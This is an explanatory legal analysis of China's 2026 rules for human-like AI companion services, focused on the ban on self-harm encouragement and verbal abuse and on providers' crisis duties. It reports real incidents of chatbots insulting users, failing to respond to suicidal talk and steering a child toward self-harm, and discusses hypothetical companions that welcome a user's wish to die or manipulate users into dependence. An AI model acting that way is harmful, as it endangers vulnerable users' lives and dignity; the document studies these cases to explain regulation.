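# China's rules on self-harm content, verbal abuse and users in crisis for human-like AI services

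## What the regulation is and which AI services it covers

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic (Human-like) AI Interactive Services ("the Measures") are a Chinese regulation on AI services that simulate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The best-known examples are companion apps, where a user talks with an artificial friend or partner over weeks or months. The Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes them as the country's first dedicated rules for such services. The Measures ban output that promotes self-harm or suicide or verbally abuses the user, and they require the provider (the organisation or person offering the service) to act when a user is in crisis.

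Five government bodies issued the Measures on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads and coordinates supervision. The other four issuers are the National Development and Reform Commission (which handles economic planning), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

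The CAC published a draft on its own on 27 December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final text came out about eleven weeks after comments closed, and providers then had a little over three months to prepare. The article numbers and several duties changed between the two versions, so some commentary from early 2026 describes provisions that are not in the final text.

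### Legal rank and earlier rules

The Measures are a departmental rule, a type of legislation that ministries and agencies issue within their own remit. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, classed them that way in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关*, 2026). Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council (the cabinet) and then departmental rules. "Measures" is a common title for such rules. "Interim" signals that the issuing bodies may revise the text later, but the Measures bind providers in the meantime and have no expiry date. The CAC's 2023 interim measures on generative AI still apply three years on.

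Because the Measures are a departmental rule, China's Legislation Law bars them from adding to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Article 1 therefore lists the laws and regulations they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. Under Article 30, regulators who find a breach first apply the penalties in existing laws and State Council regulations, and use the Measures' own, fairly small, penalties only where those contain none. China has no general AI statute that could serve as a firmer base. 贾 and 龙 (2026) pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a note on the draft for the law firm Han Kun, that the regulator had to borrow from basic laws on other subjects.

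Providers already had duties before July 2026. 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) covers any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and it requires providers to control their training data, moderate content and handle complaints. For minors, earlier rules limited time spent on video games and made mobile internet providers offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. The 2023 text also called for combating AI addiction, but Singer and Sheehan describe that call as vague and say no enforcement followed. The older rules still apply, and *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Latham & Watkins, stresses that the Measures supplement them,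 including those on algorithm filing and on labelling synthetic content.

Chen Zihan gives one reason for adding a further layer of rules in a Legal Daily (法治日报) essay, *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026). Chen traces Chinese AI rules from data and algorithms, through content, to relationships between people and machines. A regulator can block or delete a single unlawful message. But manipulation can also build up over many messages that are each lawful, and then the regulator has to look at how the provider designed the interaction and what it wanted the service to achieve. The self-harm rules cover both individual messages and the wider interaction, since the content ban concerns individual outputs, much as older rules do, while the crisis duties depend on what a provider notices about the user.

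### The scope in Article 2

Article 2 covers services that use AI to simulate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction. This interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support, in text, images, audio or video.

Latham & Watkins think the reference to the public probably excludes systems that a company runs only for internal use or for research and development. Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover apps that foreign companies supply from abroad. Latham & Watkins think it unlikely, because the 2023 measures expressly extend to foreign providers and the new Measures have no such clause. 贾 and 龙 took a wider view of the draft's territorial phrase, which the final version keeps. They reasoned that the phrase did not restrict providers to Chinese companies,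 so its literal meaning could include a service supplied from abroad to users in China.

Article 2 excludes customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, learning and education, scientific research and similar services, but only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A homework tutor that also acts as a child's confidant every evening would not be excluded merely because its maker sells it as education.

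The CAC's draft was much broader, covering any product or service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. It did not require the interaction to be ongoing, and it had no exclusions. Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that nearly every public chatbot could meet this description, since most will respond emotionally when prompted. They found support for this broad reading in the draft's extra duties for "emotional companionship services", a term the CAC did not define, because those duties would make little sense if the whole draft applied only to companions. Even so, they doubted that the CAC would put such strict requirements on all chatbots, given the cost to Chinese AI companies.

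The final text removes much of that doubt by adding the word "continuing" and the list of exclusions, and by dropping the separate category of emotional companionship services. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), another Han Kun note, treats "continuing" as the deciding word, which puts a single exchange with a customer-service bot outside the scope and long-term emotional companionship inside it.

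董 and 汪 (2026), in the law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise two remaining gaps. The term "emotional interaction" is still highly abstract, and the issuing bodies deleted the draft's definition of a provider, which had covered any organisation or person using AI to offer a human-like interactive service. That definition was loose, but without it, it is even less clear whether a company that only supplies the underlying model to an app maker counts as a provider. Article 11, which regulates pre-training and fine-tuning data, could be read as covering such a company. The crisis duties are poorly suited to model suppliers, which may not know what their customers have built and usually have no direct contact with those customers' users. 董 and 汪 propose separate, lighter duties for suppliers, and heavier ones for those that know, or should know, that a customer is using the model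 for emotional companionship.

### A general chatbot as a nightly confidant

Suppose a company markets a general chatbot for answering questions and drafting text, but one user talks to it every night about being lonely and gets comforting replies. Is the company now offering a human-like interactive service?

A question-answering tool is exempt only if it involves no continuing emotional interaction, and this user arguably has such interaction with it, so the exclusions do not settle the matter. The company's best reply is that Article 2 concerns the service a provider offers to the public, which one customer's habits do not change. 段 and colleagues give this argument some support by advising companies to classify a product by its functions.

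董 and 汪 suggest four markers for such cases, not all of which need to be present. The nightly talks meet two of them: they are a continuous exchange with the same user, and they go beyond any task into comfort. The third is whether the system adapts its replies to the user's history or preferences, so a chatbot that remembers last night's conversation comes closer to being covered than one that starts afresh. The fourth is that the service's purpose is to build something like a human relationship rather than to get a task done, which counts against including this chatbot. Article 2 does not currently require an emotional relationship to be a main function or feature of the service. 董 and 汪 would add that requirement, which would probably exclude this chatbot.

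While the draft was under revision, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed a different test, which applies to the dialogue. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, a dialogue counts as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the system's emotion recognition is switched on, the results affect what the model writes, and the replies show a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, the same chatbot could be covered when a user talks about loneliness but not when that user later wants help with a spreadsheet. This would appeal to a regulator who does not want to burden every chatbot, but the provider would have to detect the change reliably.

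TC260 had invited submissions for an accompanying standard by February 2026. In July, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still listed supporting standards among the next steps (赵, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

On the current wording, the Measures most likely do not cover a plain chatbot, even if some users confide in it. There is a strong case that they do cover it once the company adds a lasting character, a memory of the user and replies that invite the user to keep the relationship going. According to Xinhua, the companies behind the general chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced a suspension of their AI agent features shortly before the Measures took effect. This fits the view that the Measures can cover features inside a general app, although the companies may only have been cautious. If the chatbot in the example is not covered, its provider still has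 the general duties of 2023, but the Measures do not oblige it to respond to a crisis or contact anyone.

### How many people use these services

In November 2025, AI social apps in China had 70.3 million active users, making them the country's third-largest category of AI application. The figure comes from the research firm QuestMobile, as reported in Caixin's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025). It only roughly indicates how many people use services covered by the Measures, because QuestMobile's category may not match the definition in Article 2 and may exclude people who confide in a general chatbot.

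In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 primary and secondary school pupils in seven provinces and cities. Over 60% had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something was troubling them, according to 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily. Xinhua adds that more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. These answers concern AI in general, so they do not show how many pupils use companion apps.

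### The other parts of the Measures

The rules on self-harm, verbal abuse and crisis take up a small part of the text. The content ban is one of seven items in Article 8. The others prohibit politically subversive, obscene or violent content, the extraction of secrets and personal information, content that may harm minors, excessive flattery that leads to emotional dependence, emotional manipulation of users' decisions, and other unlawful activity. The crisis duties are in Article 13, and Article 12 supports them by requiring providers to collect details such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. Other articles bar providers from offering virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, and require a guardian's consent before they offer a child under 14 any other human-like interactive service. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind users of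 the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. They may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent. They must carry out a safety assessment and file it with the provincial CAC office when they launch a service, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check those assessments. Under Article 6, the state encourages uses in culture, childcare, companionship for older people and support for groups with particular needs. Article 31 requires services that extend into health care or finance to meet the rules of the authorities in those fields as well.

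## What AI services are forbidden to say to users

Article 8(2) bans content that harms users' physical health by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at self-harm, suicide and the like (鼓励、美化、暗示自残自杀等损害用户身体健康). It also bans content that harms users' personal dignity and mental health through verbal violence and the like (语言暴力等损害用户人格尊严与心理健康). The Chinese text quoted here is from Xinhua's reprint.

The 2023 measures on generative AI already prohibit violent content and forbid harming other people's physical and mental health. Article 8(2) of the rules on human-like AI services explicitly mentions suicide and abuse of the user, which the 2023 measures do not.

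### Encouraging, glorifying and hinting

"Encourage" (鼓励) is the easiest of the three verbs to apply. It covers a reply that urges the user to go ahead, approves of a plan or praises the user's resolve. It fits less well when a reply gives practical information in a neutral tone, and the list has no verb such as "assist" or "instruct" to cover that case. The CAC is very unlikely to accept such a reply to a user in danger, but it would have to treat the reply as a hint or rely on the words "and the like".

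The Chinese term translated as "glorify" (美化) literally means "to make beautiful." A reply can glorify suicide or self-harm without urging the user to do anything. For example, a character does this if it describes suicide as a peaceful reunion or treats self-harm as proof of love, even if the conversation is about someone else.

"Hint at" (暗示) is the hardest verb to define. On a broad reading, it includes any allusion to suicide, so the ban would cover a good deal of literature and most conversations about grief. On a narrow reading, a hint is an indirect invitation that conveys approval without stating it. The narrow reading fits better because the two verbs beside it both involve approval and the clause later mentions harm to health.

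Even on the narrow reading, a provider cannot find hints with a list of forbidden words. Commenting on the draft, which used the same three verbs, 贾 and 龙 noted that whether an image carries a forbidden message may depend on a colour or a detail with a special meaning. Conversation poses a similar problem. In the American lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user of the companion service Character.AI, the plaintiff said that the boy had spoken both of suicide and of getting free, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). If a user has been using a phrase like that to mean death, an affectionate reply that repeats it can be a hint, even if the reply would seem harmless on its own.

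### How far "and the like" extends

Both halves of the ban contain the character 等, which in Chinese drafting can either close a complete list or leave a list open. Here it most likely leaves the list open, because nothing marks the examples as complete and Article 8 ends with a catch-all item on other unlawful activities. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation keeps the character, but the English summary by Latham & Watkins omits it in both places, which makes the ban look narrower than it is in the Chinese text.

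The list is open, but anything a regulator adds should resemble the examples already on it. Likely additions involving physical harm include urging someone with an eating disorder to eat less and persuading a patient to stop taking necessary medicine. Threats and sustained humiliation could also be added because they are close to verbal violence. An AI companion's bad advice about running shoes may cause an injury too, but it probably wouldn't be covered because it is so different from encouraging suicide.

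Because the prohibitions are open-ended, providers cannot draw up a full list of banned replies in advance. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that companies may struggle to identify the risks and their reasonable limits under the Measures, and that some preferred suspending features to risking a breach.

### Whether the ban requires actual harm

If an AI companion encourages an adult to self-harm, but the user is unaffected and closes the app, the provider has broken Article 8(2) only if "harming users' physical health" describes the kind of content rather than its result. On that reading, the breach occurs as soon as the system produces the reply.

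There is a reasonable argument that Article 8(2) applies only when content actually causes harm. Article 8(4), the rule for minors, twice uses the word "may" (可能) to cover content that could affect their health, but Article 8(2) has no such word. The issuing bodies evidently knew how to prohibit content that might cause harm, and they did not do so for adults.

The item's wording and history favour the other reading, under which a breach does not require an injury. The item forbids generating content, and in the Chinese sentence the phrase about harm modifies the noun "content". Article 7(5) of the CAC's draft instead prohibited harming users' physical health by encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, also summarised the draft as a ban on harming users through such conduct. The final version replaced this with a ban on generating the content.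 Article 30 also sets a separate, higher fine for breaches that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. The separate fine would serve much less purpose if every breach of the self-harm rule already required an injury.

So the ban most likely applies to the kind of content that tends to cause harm, whether or not this particular user is harmed. On this reading, the phrase about health still helps to exclude remarks such as a character calling a dull film "painful enough to die of", which mentions death but has no tendency to hurt the listener. It is less clear whether a regulator should judge that tendency by the effect on an ordinary user or on the person in the conversation. A remark that most people would shrug off may be dangerous to someone who has just described a suicide plan, and a provider that has read the plan would have difficulty defending the remark on the grounds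 that it wouldn't harm an ordinary user.

A user who sues for compensation faces a different test from a regulator applying Article 8(2). In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against the operator of a language model that had given a wrong campus address and promised to pay if it was mistaken. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reads the ruling as part of a fault-based approach to civil liability for generative AI. Under Article 8(2), the regulator does not need to show that the user suffered a loss, and the item does not mention intent. Fault can still affect the penalty, because China's Administrative Penalty Law generally spares a party that proves it was not at fault.

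### Verbal violence and dignity

The Measures do not define verbal violence. The closest definition in Chinese internet regulation is in the Provisions on the Governance of Online Violence Information, which the CAC and three other bodies issued in 2024. It covers pile-ons, in which people direct a concentrated mass of posts at one individual. The posts may contain insults, defamation, incitement to hatred, threats or invasions of privacy. It also includes accusations, mockery, belittling and discrimination that affect physical or mental health.

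The definition describes a pile-on, so it doesn't fully fit a chatbot that abuses one user in a private conversation, but the types of content it lists carry over fairly well. Mockery and belittling count only if they affect the person's health, a condition that doesn't apply to outright insults or threats. By analogy, a crude insult from a companion chatbot would count as verbal violence whether or not it affected the user's health, while sarcasm would count only if it were cutting or persistent enough to do so.

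Companion apps imitate partners and friends, so domestic life may be a better comparison than a public forum. China's Anti-Domestic Violence Law treats verbal abuse as domestic violence when it is frequent. Under a similar test, one rude reply would not be enough. But Article 8(2) does not mention frequency, so a regulator could argue that a single serious insult violates it.

The other key term is personal dignity (人格尊严). Article 109 of the Civil Code protects the dignity of natural persons. Article 990 lists personality rights such as life, health, reputation and privacy, and adds that people have other personality interests arising from personal freedom and dignity. The Code does not define dignity, partly so that the term can cover wrongs that the listed rights miss. The draft listed the Civil Code first among its legal bases. The final Article 1 no longer names it, so the Code can help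 interpret the term but is not a stated basis for the rule.

Dignity matters here because protecting reputation alone would not cover most abuse by a chatbot. Article 1024 of the Civil Code defines reputation as how society regards a person's character, standing, ability and credit. If a companion chatbot calls its user worthless in a private conversation, the insult can be an affront to dignity even though nobody else hears it and the user's reputation is unchanged.

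Article 8(2) applies when a companion verbally abuses its user. Article 8(1), which forbids content that insults or defames others, applies when the victim is a third person, as when a user asks the companion to write a cruel post about a classmate. The user could arguably also count as an "other" from the provider's point of view, but this matters little because both items prohibit the output.

Cui Jingzi interprets dignity much more broadly in a November 2026 essay in Legal Daily (法治日报). Cui argues that dignity requires users to remain able to think independently and make informed decisions, and that providers must not treat them as objects or sources of data. To prevent manipulation and protect consent, Cui says providers should explain the service's limits and important charges, let users adjust the features that strengthen the emotional bond, and stop at once when a user wants to leave.

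The narrower sense of dignity, freedom from degrading treatment, fits Article 8(2) better because the word appears there next to verbal violence, and the items on dependence and manipulation cover flattery separately. The broader view is plausible as an account of dignity in general. On that view, a companion can violate dignity without a harsh word, by flattering a lonely person into spending money.

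The phrase "dignity and mental health" is also ambiguous. It probably lists two interests that abuse usually damages together, so an attack on either would be enough. On a strict reading, "and" requires an attack on both, and a provider could argue that a passing insult offended the user without affecting their mental health. But that reading would give resilient users less protection against degrading treatment than fragile ones.

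### The insults from Tencent's Yuanbao

Two incidents in early 2026 show that a chatbot can insult a user without provocation. One involved Yuanbao, a Tencent chatbot that is available inside the messaging app WeChat and has tens of millions of daily users. In the first days of January, a user complained on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had answered coding requests with hostile messages, including "Get lost", and had called one request dumb, according to a South China Morning Post report carried in The Star as *It's HAL out there* (2026). Tencent apologised and described the replies as a rare malfunction. The company had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing wrong to trigger them, the news site EyeShenzhen (2026) reported.

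In the February case, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image on Chinese New Year's Eve and tried several times to adjust it. The system then replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). Tencent confirmed the incident and attributed it to abnormal output during a multi-turn conversation.

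Both incidents came before the Measures took effect, and the content ban would probably not have applied anyway, because helping with code and making a greeting card do not involve the continuing emotional interaction that Article 2 requires. The same words from a companion app would be a strong case of verbal violence. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the February insult as a violation of the user's personality rights. That summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it carries little legal weight. Tencent's account is more useful to other providers, because it implies that checking users' messages for provocation would not have prevented the January insults.

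### The stricter rule for minors

Article 8(4) protects users under 18 from a wider range of content. Providers may not generate content for them that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, cause extreme emotion or draw them into bad habits, or that may otherwise affect their physical or mental health. A possible effect is enough, even if the content does not encourage or glorify anything. An English summary by the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, reflects this difference by describing the rule for minors in terms of what content "could" do and the general ban in terms of content that encourages self-harm.

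The rule can therefore cover material that is lawful for adults. A sad and truthful story about a suicide might cause extreme emotion in a 15-year-old, even if the narrator condemns the act. Taken literally, "may affect" would also cover much ordinary fiction, and the Measures give no test of how likely or serious the effect must be.

It also matters whether the provider knows the user's age. Article 14 requires effective measures to identify minors. Xue Jun told National Business Daily that even after a user passes an initial check, the provider should verify their age again if their behaviour suggests that the stated age is false. The newspaper's report also describes a case, covered by the Chinese news site CNR in 2025, in which an AI chat app steered a ten-year-old girl towards sexual talk and self-harm. The girl had told the character her age, so there was no need to infer it from her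 behaviour. Encouraging self-harm would also breach the general ban.

### Dependence and manipulation

Article 8(5) forbids excessive flattery that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships. Article 8(6) forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. 段 and colleagues describe these two bans and the content ban as three red lines that protect life and health, real relationships and users' decisions. They stress that the Measures target improper manipulation through simulated emotion, and that emotional expression itself remains lawful.

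The items overlap in practice. An AI companion that flatters its user by agreeing with everything may also agree that the user's life is worthless, which would break the self-harm rule. On manipulation, the law professor Zhang Li told 法治日报 that companies should not exploit a user's illness, age or similar disadvantage to induce unreasonable spending or transfers of property.

Article 7(5) of the draft listed emotional manipulation with verbal violence as a way of harming users' dignity and mental health. A separate item covered inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps". The final text moves emotional manipulation into the item on unreasonable decisions.

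The change narrows the express ban. For example, a companion might make its user feel guilty at the end of every conversation, so that the user becomes anxious but spends no money and makes no obviously foolish choice. The draft covered this if it harmed the user's dignity and mental health. Under the final text, a regulator would have to argue that inducing guilt resembles verbal violence, or that it induces dependence and damages real relationships. If the companion keeps the conversation going after the user asks to leave, the duty in Article 19 to let users exit applies more directly.

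A second change is who must follow the rule. The draft's Article 7 applied to "providing and using" human-like services, so a user who coaxed a character into glorifying suicide could have broken it. Article 8 of the final text applies only to providing the service. This spares a distressed person from being treated as an offender because of what a chatbot wrote in reply. Users must still follow the 2023 measures, which cover both providing and using generative AI and require a provider to warn, restrict or cut off a user it finds using the service for illegal activity.

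### Four cases

An adult and an AI companion might write a story together in which a character dies by suicide. Article 8(2) has no exception for fiction. If the story presents the death as beautiful or as the right answer to the character's troubles, it glorifies suicide, and being fiction is a weak defence. If it shows despair and loss without approval, it is lawful under the narrow reading of "hint at". The view of 段 and colleagues that emotional expression is not the target supports this result, but regulators have not confirmed it, and a cautious provider may block such stories altogether.

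JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm*, the content rule of a role-play service, draws a workable line. It allows suicidal thoughts and attempts in serious narratives but forbids presenting suicide as positive, inevitable, justified or glamorous. This company policy has no force in Chinese law, but it shows how a provider could turn the word "glorify" into instructions for reviewers. The line is less reliable when the suicidal character shares the user's name, job and worries, because the companion may then be discussing the user's own death. The provider should judge the replies with that in mind. If the user is a minor, even a restrained version of the story could breach Article 8(4) because it might provoke extreme emotion.

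If a user asks how many people die by suicide each year and whether the rate is falling, an accurate answer does not breach the ban, because it does not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide. The ban would apply only if "hint at" covered any mention of suicide, and that reading would also prohibit information about prevention. The Measures apply when the user asks in a companion app, but the nature of the answer is the same. The provider has to present the answer more carefully to a minor because "may affect" is so wide, but a plain figure is unlikely to be a breach. If the user has been talking about wanting to die, giving the figure is still lawful, but Article 13 may require the provider to do more.

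**A character that welcomes a wish to die.** If a user tells an artificial partner that they want to die and the partner answers that it is waiting for them, the reply is clearly a breach. It encourages suicide and probably glorifies it, even if it is tender and contains no direct instruction. On the better reading of the harm clause, the provider is in breach even if the user never acts. The provider would still be responsible if the user had designed the character, because the provider's system generated the reply.

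If a user mentions suicide and the AI partner changes the subject to dinner, that may be a serious failure, but it does not break the content ban because the reply does not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide. The plaintiff in the Character.AI case made a similar complaint, that the system gave no protective prompt when the boy spoke of suicide. In China, such a complaint falls mainly under the crisis duties.

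An adult may ask a character to insult them, perhaps for comedy or as a harsh fitness coach. Article 8(2) has no exception for consent. A provider could argue that dignity includes the freedom to choose one's own entertainment, and Cui's emphasis on informed and autonomous decisions partly supports this. The provider could also argue that teasing a willing user is not violence in any ordinary sense. But the ban also protects mental health, which insults can harm even when the user consents, and the users who ask for them may be people who already think badly of themselves.

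Mild teasing that stops on request is probably lawful, but persistently trying to convince users that they are worthless is probably not, even if they ask for it. The wording is unclear about cases in between. The uncertainty is greatest when users write the personas themselves, because the provider cannot review every character's instructions as it does its own. According to National Business Daily, the agent features that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended were user-built in this way.

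### How providers keep such content out

The ban applies to generating the content, so deleting a reply after the user has read it is too late. Providers have to influence what the model tends to write and check what it has written. Latham & Watkins lists training data checks, output filtering and content moderation as examples of how to comply.

Article 11 requires providers to clean and label their training data, inspect it routinely and assess the safety of any synthetic data they use. It also names two techniques for making output safer, negative sampling and adversarial training. Negative sampling trains the model on examples of unwanted replies to make similar ones less likely. In adversarial training, testers try to draw out forbidden replies, for instance with a role-play that moves from heartbreak towards suicide, and developers then train the model to respond properly to the prompts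 that succeeded. Removing every mention of suicide from the data would be a poor solution, because the model has to understand a user who brings it up.

Training makes forbidden replies less likely but can't rule them out, so a provider also needs a filter. Typically a separate classifier scores each draft reply, and the system replaces the draft if the score passes a threshold. This works best on open encouragement and crude insults. To catch a hint, the classifier has to read the earlier conversation as well as the latest reply. Tests made up of single questions would also miss a fault that appears only after several turns, as Tencent's explanation of the February insult suggests. A strict threshold stops more harmful replies but also blocks acceptable ones, such as the answer to the statistics question and the restrained tragedy.

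Article 9 requires technical measures and staff for content management, suited to the service's type, size and users. It sets no ratio of reviewers to users. Reviewers cannot read every message before it goes out, but they can examine flagged conversations and complaints, decide borderline cases and report their decisions to the people who maintain the filter and the model. A service that lets users build their own characters has reason to employ more reviewers than one with a few fixed characters. Zhang Li, speaking to 法治日报 about companion robots, recommended testing for safety and extreme scenarios during development and keeping records of the ethics review. Such records would also help a provider that later has to show it was not at fault.

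Under Article 9 of the 2023 measures, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, which is heavier than that of a platform hosting other people's posts. It cannot pass this responsibility to its users or blame the model. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers unlawful output to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report to the authorities.

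## What providers must do when a user shows signs of crisis

Article 13 of the Measures requires providers to notice when a user is at risk and to respond, and in the most serious cases to contact someone the user knows. The content ban does not cover a companion app that produces nothing forbidden but does nothing for a user in danger. Article 13 applies to users of all ages, and children and older people have additional protections.

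### The two levels of response

Article 13 gives providers a general duty to promptly identify the safety risks that users face and take suitable emergency measures, while protecting users' privacy and personal information. Its second paragraph sets two levels of response.

The lower level applies when the provider finds a user in extreme emotion. In City-Yuwa's translation, the provider must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. Comforting the user meets only the first of these requirements. For example, a character that tells a sobbing user it will always be there has not encouraged them to turn to anyone else, and may feed the dependence that Article 8(5) forbids. At this level, the provider does not have to tell another person about the user's state.

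The higher level applies when a user clearly shows they are in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide. The provider must then take necessary measures to intervene, such as providing suitable assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Few adults have a guardian, so for most this means the friend or relative whose details they gave the provider.

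The same response is required when a user faces or has already suffered a major financial loss. The obvious case is someone about to send their savings to a fraudster. The duty most sensibly covers losses that are still unfolding or have just happened, because Article 13 is about emergency measures and calling a relative about an old bankruptcy would serve no purpose. But the Measures set no minimum sum and no time limit on past losses, so read literally, the duty also covers a user who mentions a bankruptcy from ten years ago.

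The rules are less clear on whether a stated plan for suicide is enough for the higher level, or whether the user must already be acting on it. The words "carrying out" could support the stricter requirement, but Latham & Watkins summarise the trigger as intent. Theirs is the better reading, because a provider that waited for the act would often contact the family too late. The user also need not state the plan explicitly. The draft referred to users who expressly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm, whereas the final version refers to what the user clearly shows, which could include a photograph or a series of farewell messages. A vague wish not to wake up tomorrow would probably stay at the lower level.

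Both levels begin when the provider discovers the user's condition. A provider can't avoid them by not looking for signs of crisis, because the general duty requires it to identify risks. Article 13 sets no standard of accuracy, so a provider whose reasonable detection system misses a carefully veiled message has a fair argument that it complied. 段 and colleagues describe the duty as a minimum responsibility to identify and respond to risks, which also suggests that the Measures do not make the provider answerable for every outcome.

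The same lawyers write that the provider must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary" (必要时). This reading is probably too lenient, because in City-Yuwa's translation "necessary" describes the measures used to intervene, not the duty to contact someone. Latham & Watkins' summary doesn't attach that condition to the duty either. So a provider that has handled the conversation well and thinks the user is calmer should still contact the guardian or emergency contact.

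The opening words on privacy affect how the provider carries out each step. It must analyse intimate messages to notice a crisis and disclose something about the user when it calls a relative. Article 16 forbids giving conversation data to third parties unless a law provides otherwise or the person concerned clearly agrees. The Measures rank below a law, so Article 13 alone may not be a sufficient basis for disclosing the data. The provider can obtain agreement in advance through its service contract or rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows processing without consent when necessary in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property.

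Neither basis justifies forwarding the whole chat. It will usually be enough to tell the contact that the user may be in danger and needs someone with them. Cui Jingzi argues on similar grounds that providers should collect monitoring data only for protection and should not use safety as a reason to gather more.

### The duties that make a response possible

Providers must prepare for these emergencies in advance. Article 9 requires them to have risk plans and emergency response procedures. Article 10 lists the safety capabilities they must have, including mental-health protection, warnings about over-dependence and guidance on emotional boundaries. It also requires providers to deploy safety measures at the same time as the functions they protect, so a company can't launch an artificial partner and add crisis detection later.

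Article 12 requires the provider to sign a service agreement with each user, who must register and supply the contact details. It does not require the provider to check that the number works or to ask the named person whether they are willing to act. A user could enter the number of a former partner, who might first hear of the arrangement when the provider called.

董 and 汪 think the Measures rely too heavily on age in deciding who needs special protection. An adult with a serious mental illness has the same status as any other adult. They propose adding a sentence to Article 13 requiring providers to collect contact details at registration from minors, older people and users with intellectual disabilities or mental-health problems. This would change little, since Article 12 already requires providers to ask everyone for these details.

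董 and 汪's other proposals go further. Before a user opens a highly immersive feature, such as a customised partner, the provider would assess the user's risk through questionnaires and behaviour. It would repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed markedly. Users could submit a medical report, challenge the result and ask for a person to review it. 董 and 汪 say that the assessment is not a diagnosis and that providers should not normally use it to exclude anyone. But they also want providers to get a designated contact's consent before offering emotional companionship to a user with mental-health problems. This conflicts with their aim of avoiding exclusion, because the user would be excluded if the contact refused.

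For minors, Article 14 requires a "minor mode" that lets guardians receive alerts about safety risks. These can concern any safety risk, so a parent may hear of a problem well before the child is in an extreme situation. Article 13 then requires the provider itself to contact the guardian or emergency contact, and the provider can't assume that an app notification is enough.

Guardian alerts also depend on the service knowing that the user is a child. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that the privacy policy of Maoxiang, a companion app owned by ByteDance, said only that the app "may" require age verification as of 15 July 2026. Minor mode started only if users stated that they were under age, or if they or a guardian switched it on. The article adds that children can get around registration checks with an adult's identity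 number or phone number. A child who does so has no guardian alerts, and their emergency contact may be a friend of the same age.

Article 15 requires providers to guide older users in healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to their enquiries and requests for help. In City-Yuwa's translation, these requests relate to using the service. The article plainly covers an older man who asks how to cancel a subscription. If he writes that he has fallen and can't get up, Article 13 is the more natural basis for a response, because he is describing a danger to his health.

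A companion should not fall under the health authorities' rules through Article 31 just for calming a distressed user and suggesting that they see a doctor, because Article 13 requires every provider to reply this way. Offering to diagnose depression or advising on medication goes much further, and China's Mental Health Law bars even human psychological counsellors from diagnosing or treating mental disorders. Cui recommends that services offering psychological support state clearly that they lack professional qualifications, so that users do not trust them for the wrong reasons.

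### What changed from the draft

The CAC's December 2025 draft described the crisis response in more detail. Article 11 contained most of the crisis provisions, Article 13 added duties towards older users, and Article 23 required providers to restrict and report certain users.

| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Be able to recognise the user's state; assess emotions and dependence (Art. 11) | Identify safety risks promptly (Art. 13) |
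| Extreme emotion | Take "necessary measures" to intervene (Art. 11) | Generate soothing content and encourage the user to seek help (Art. 13) |
| High-risk tendencies threatening life, health or property | Use preset reply templates to soothe and encourage help-seeking; offer routes to professional help (Art. 11) | No separate level |
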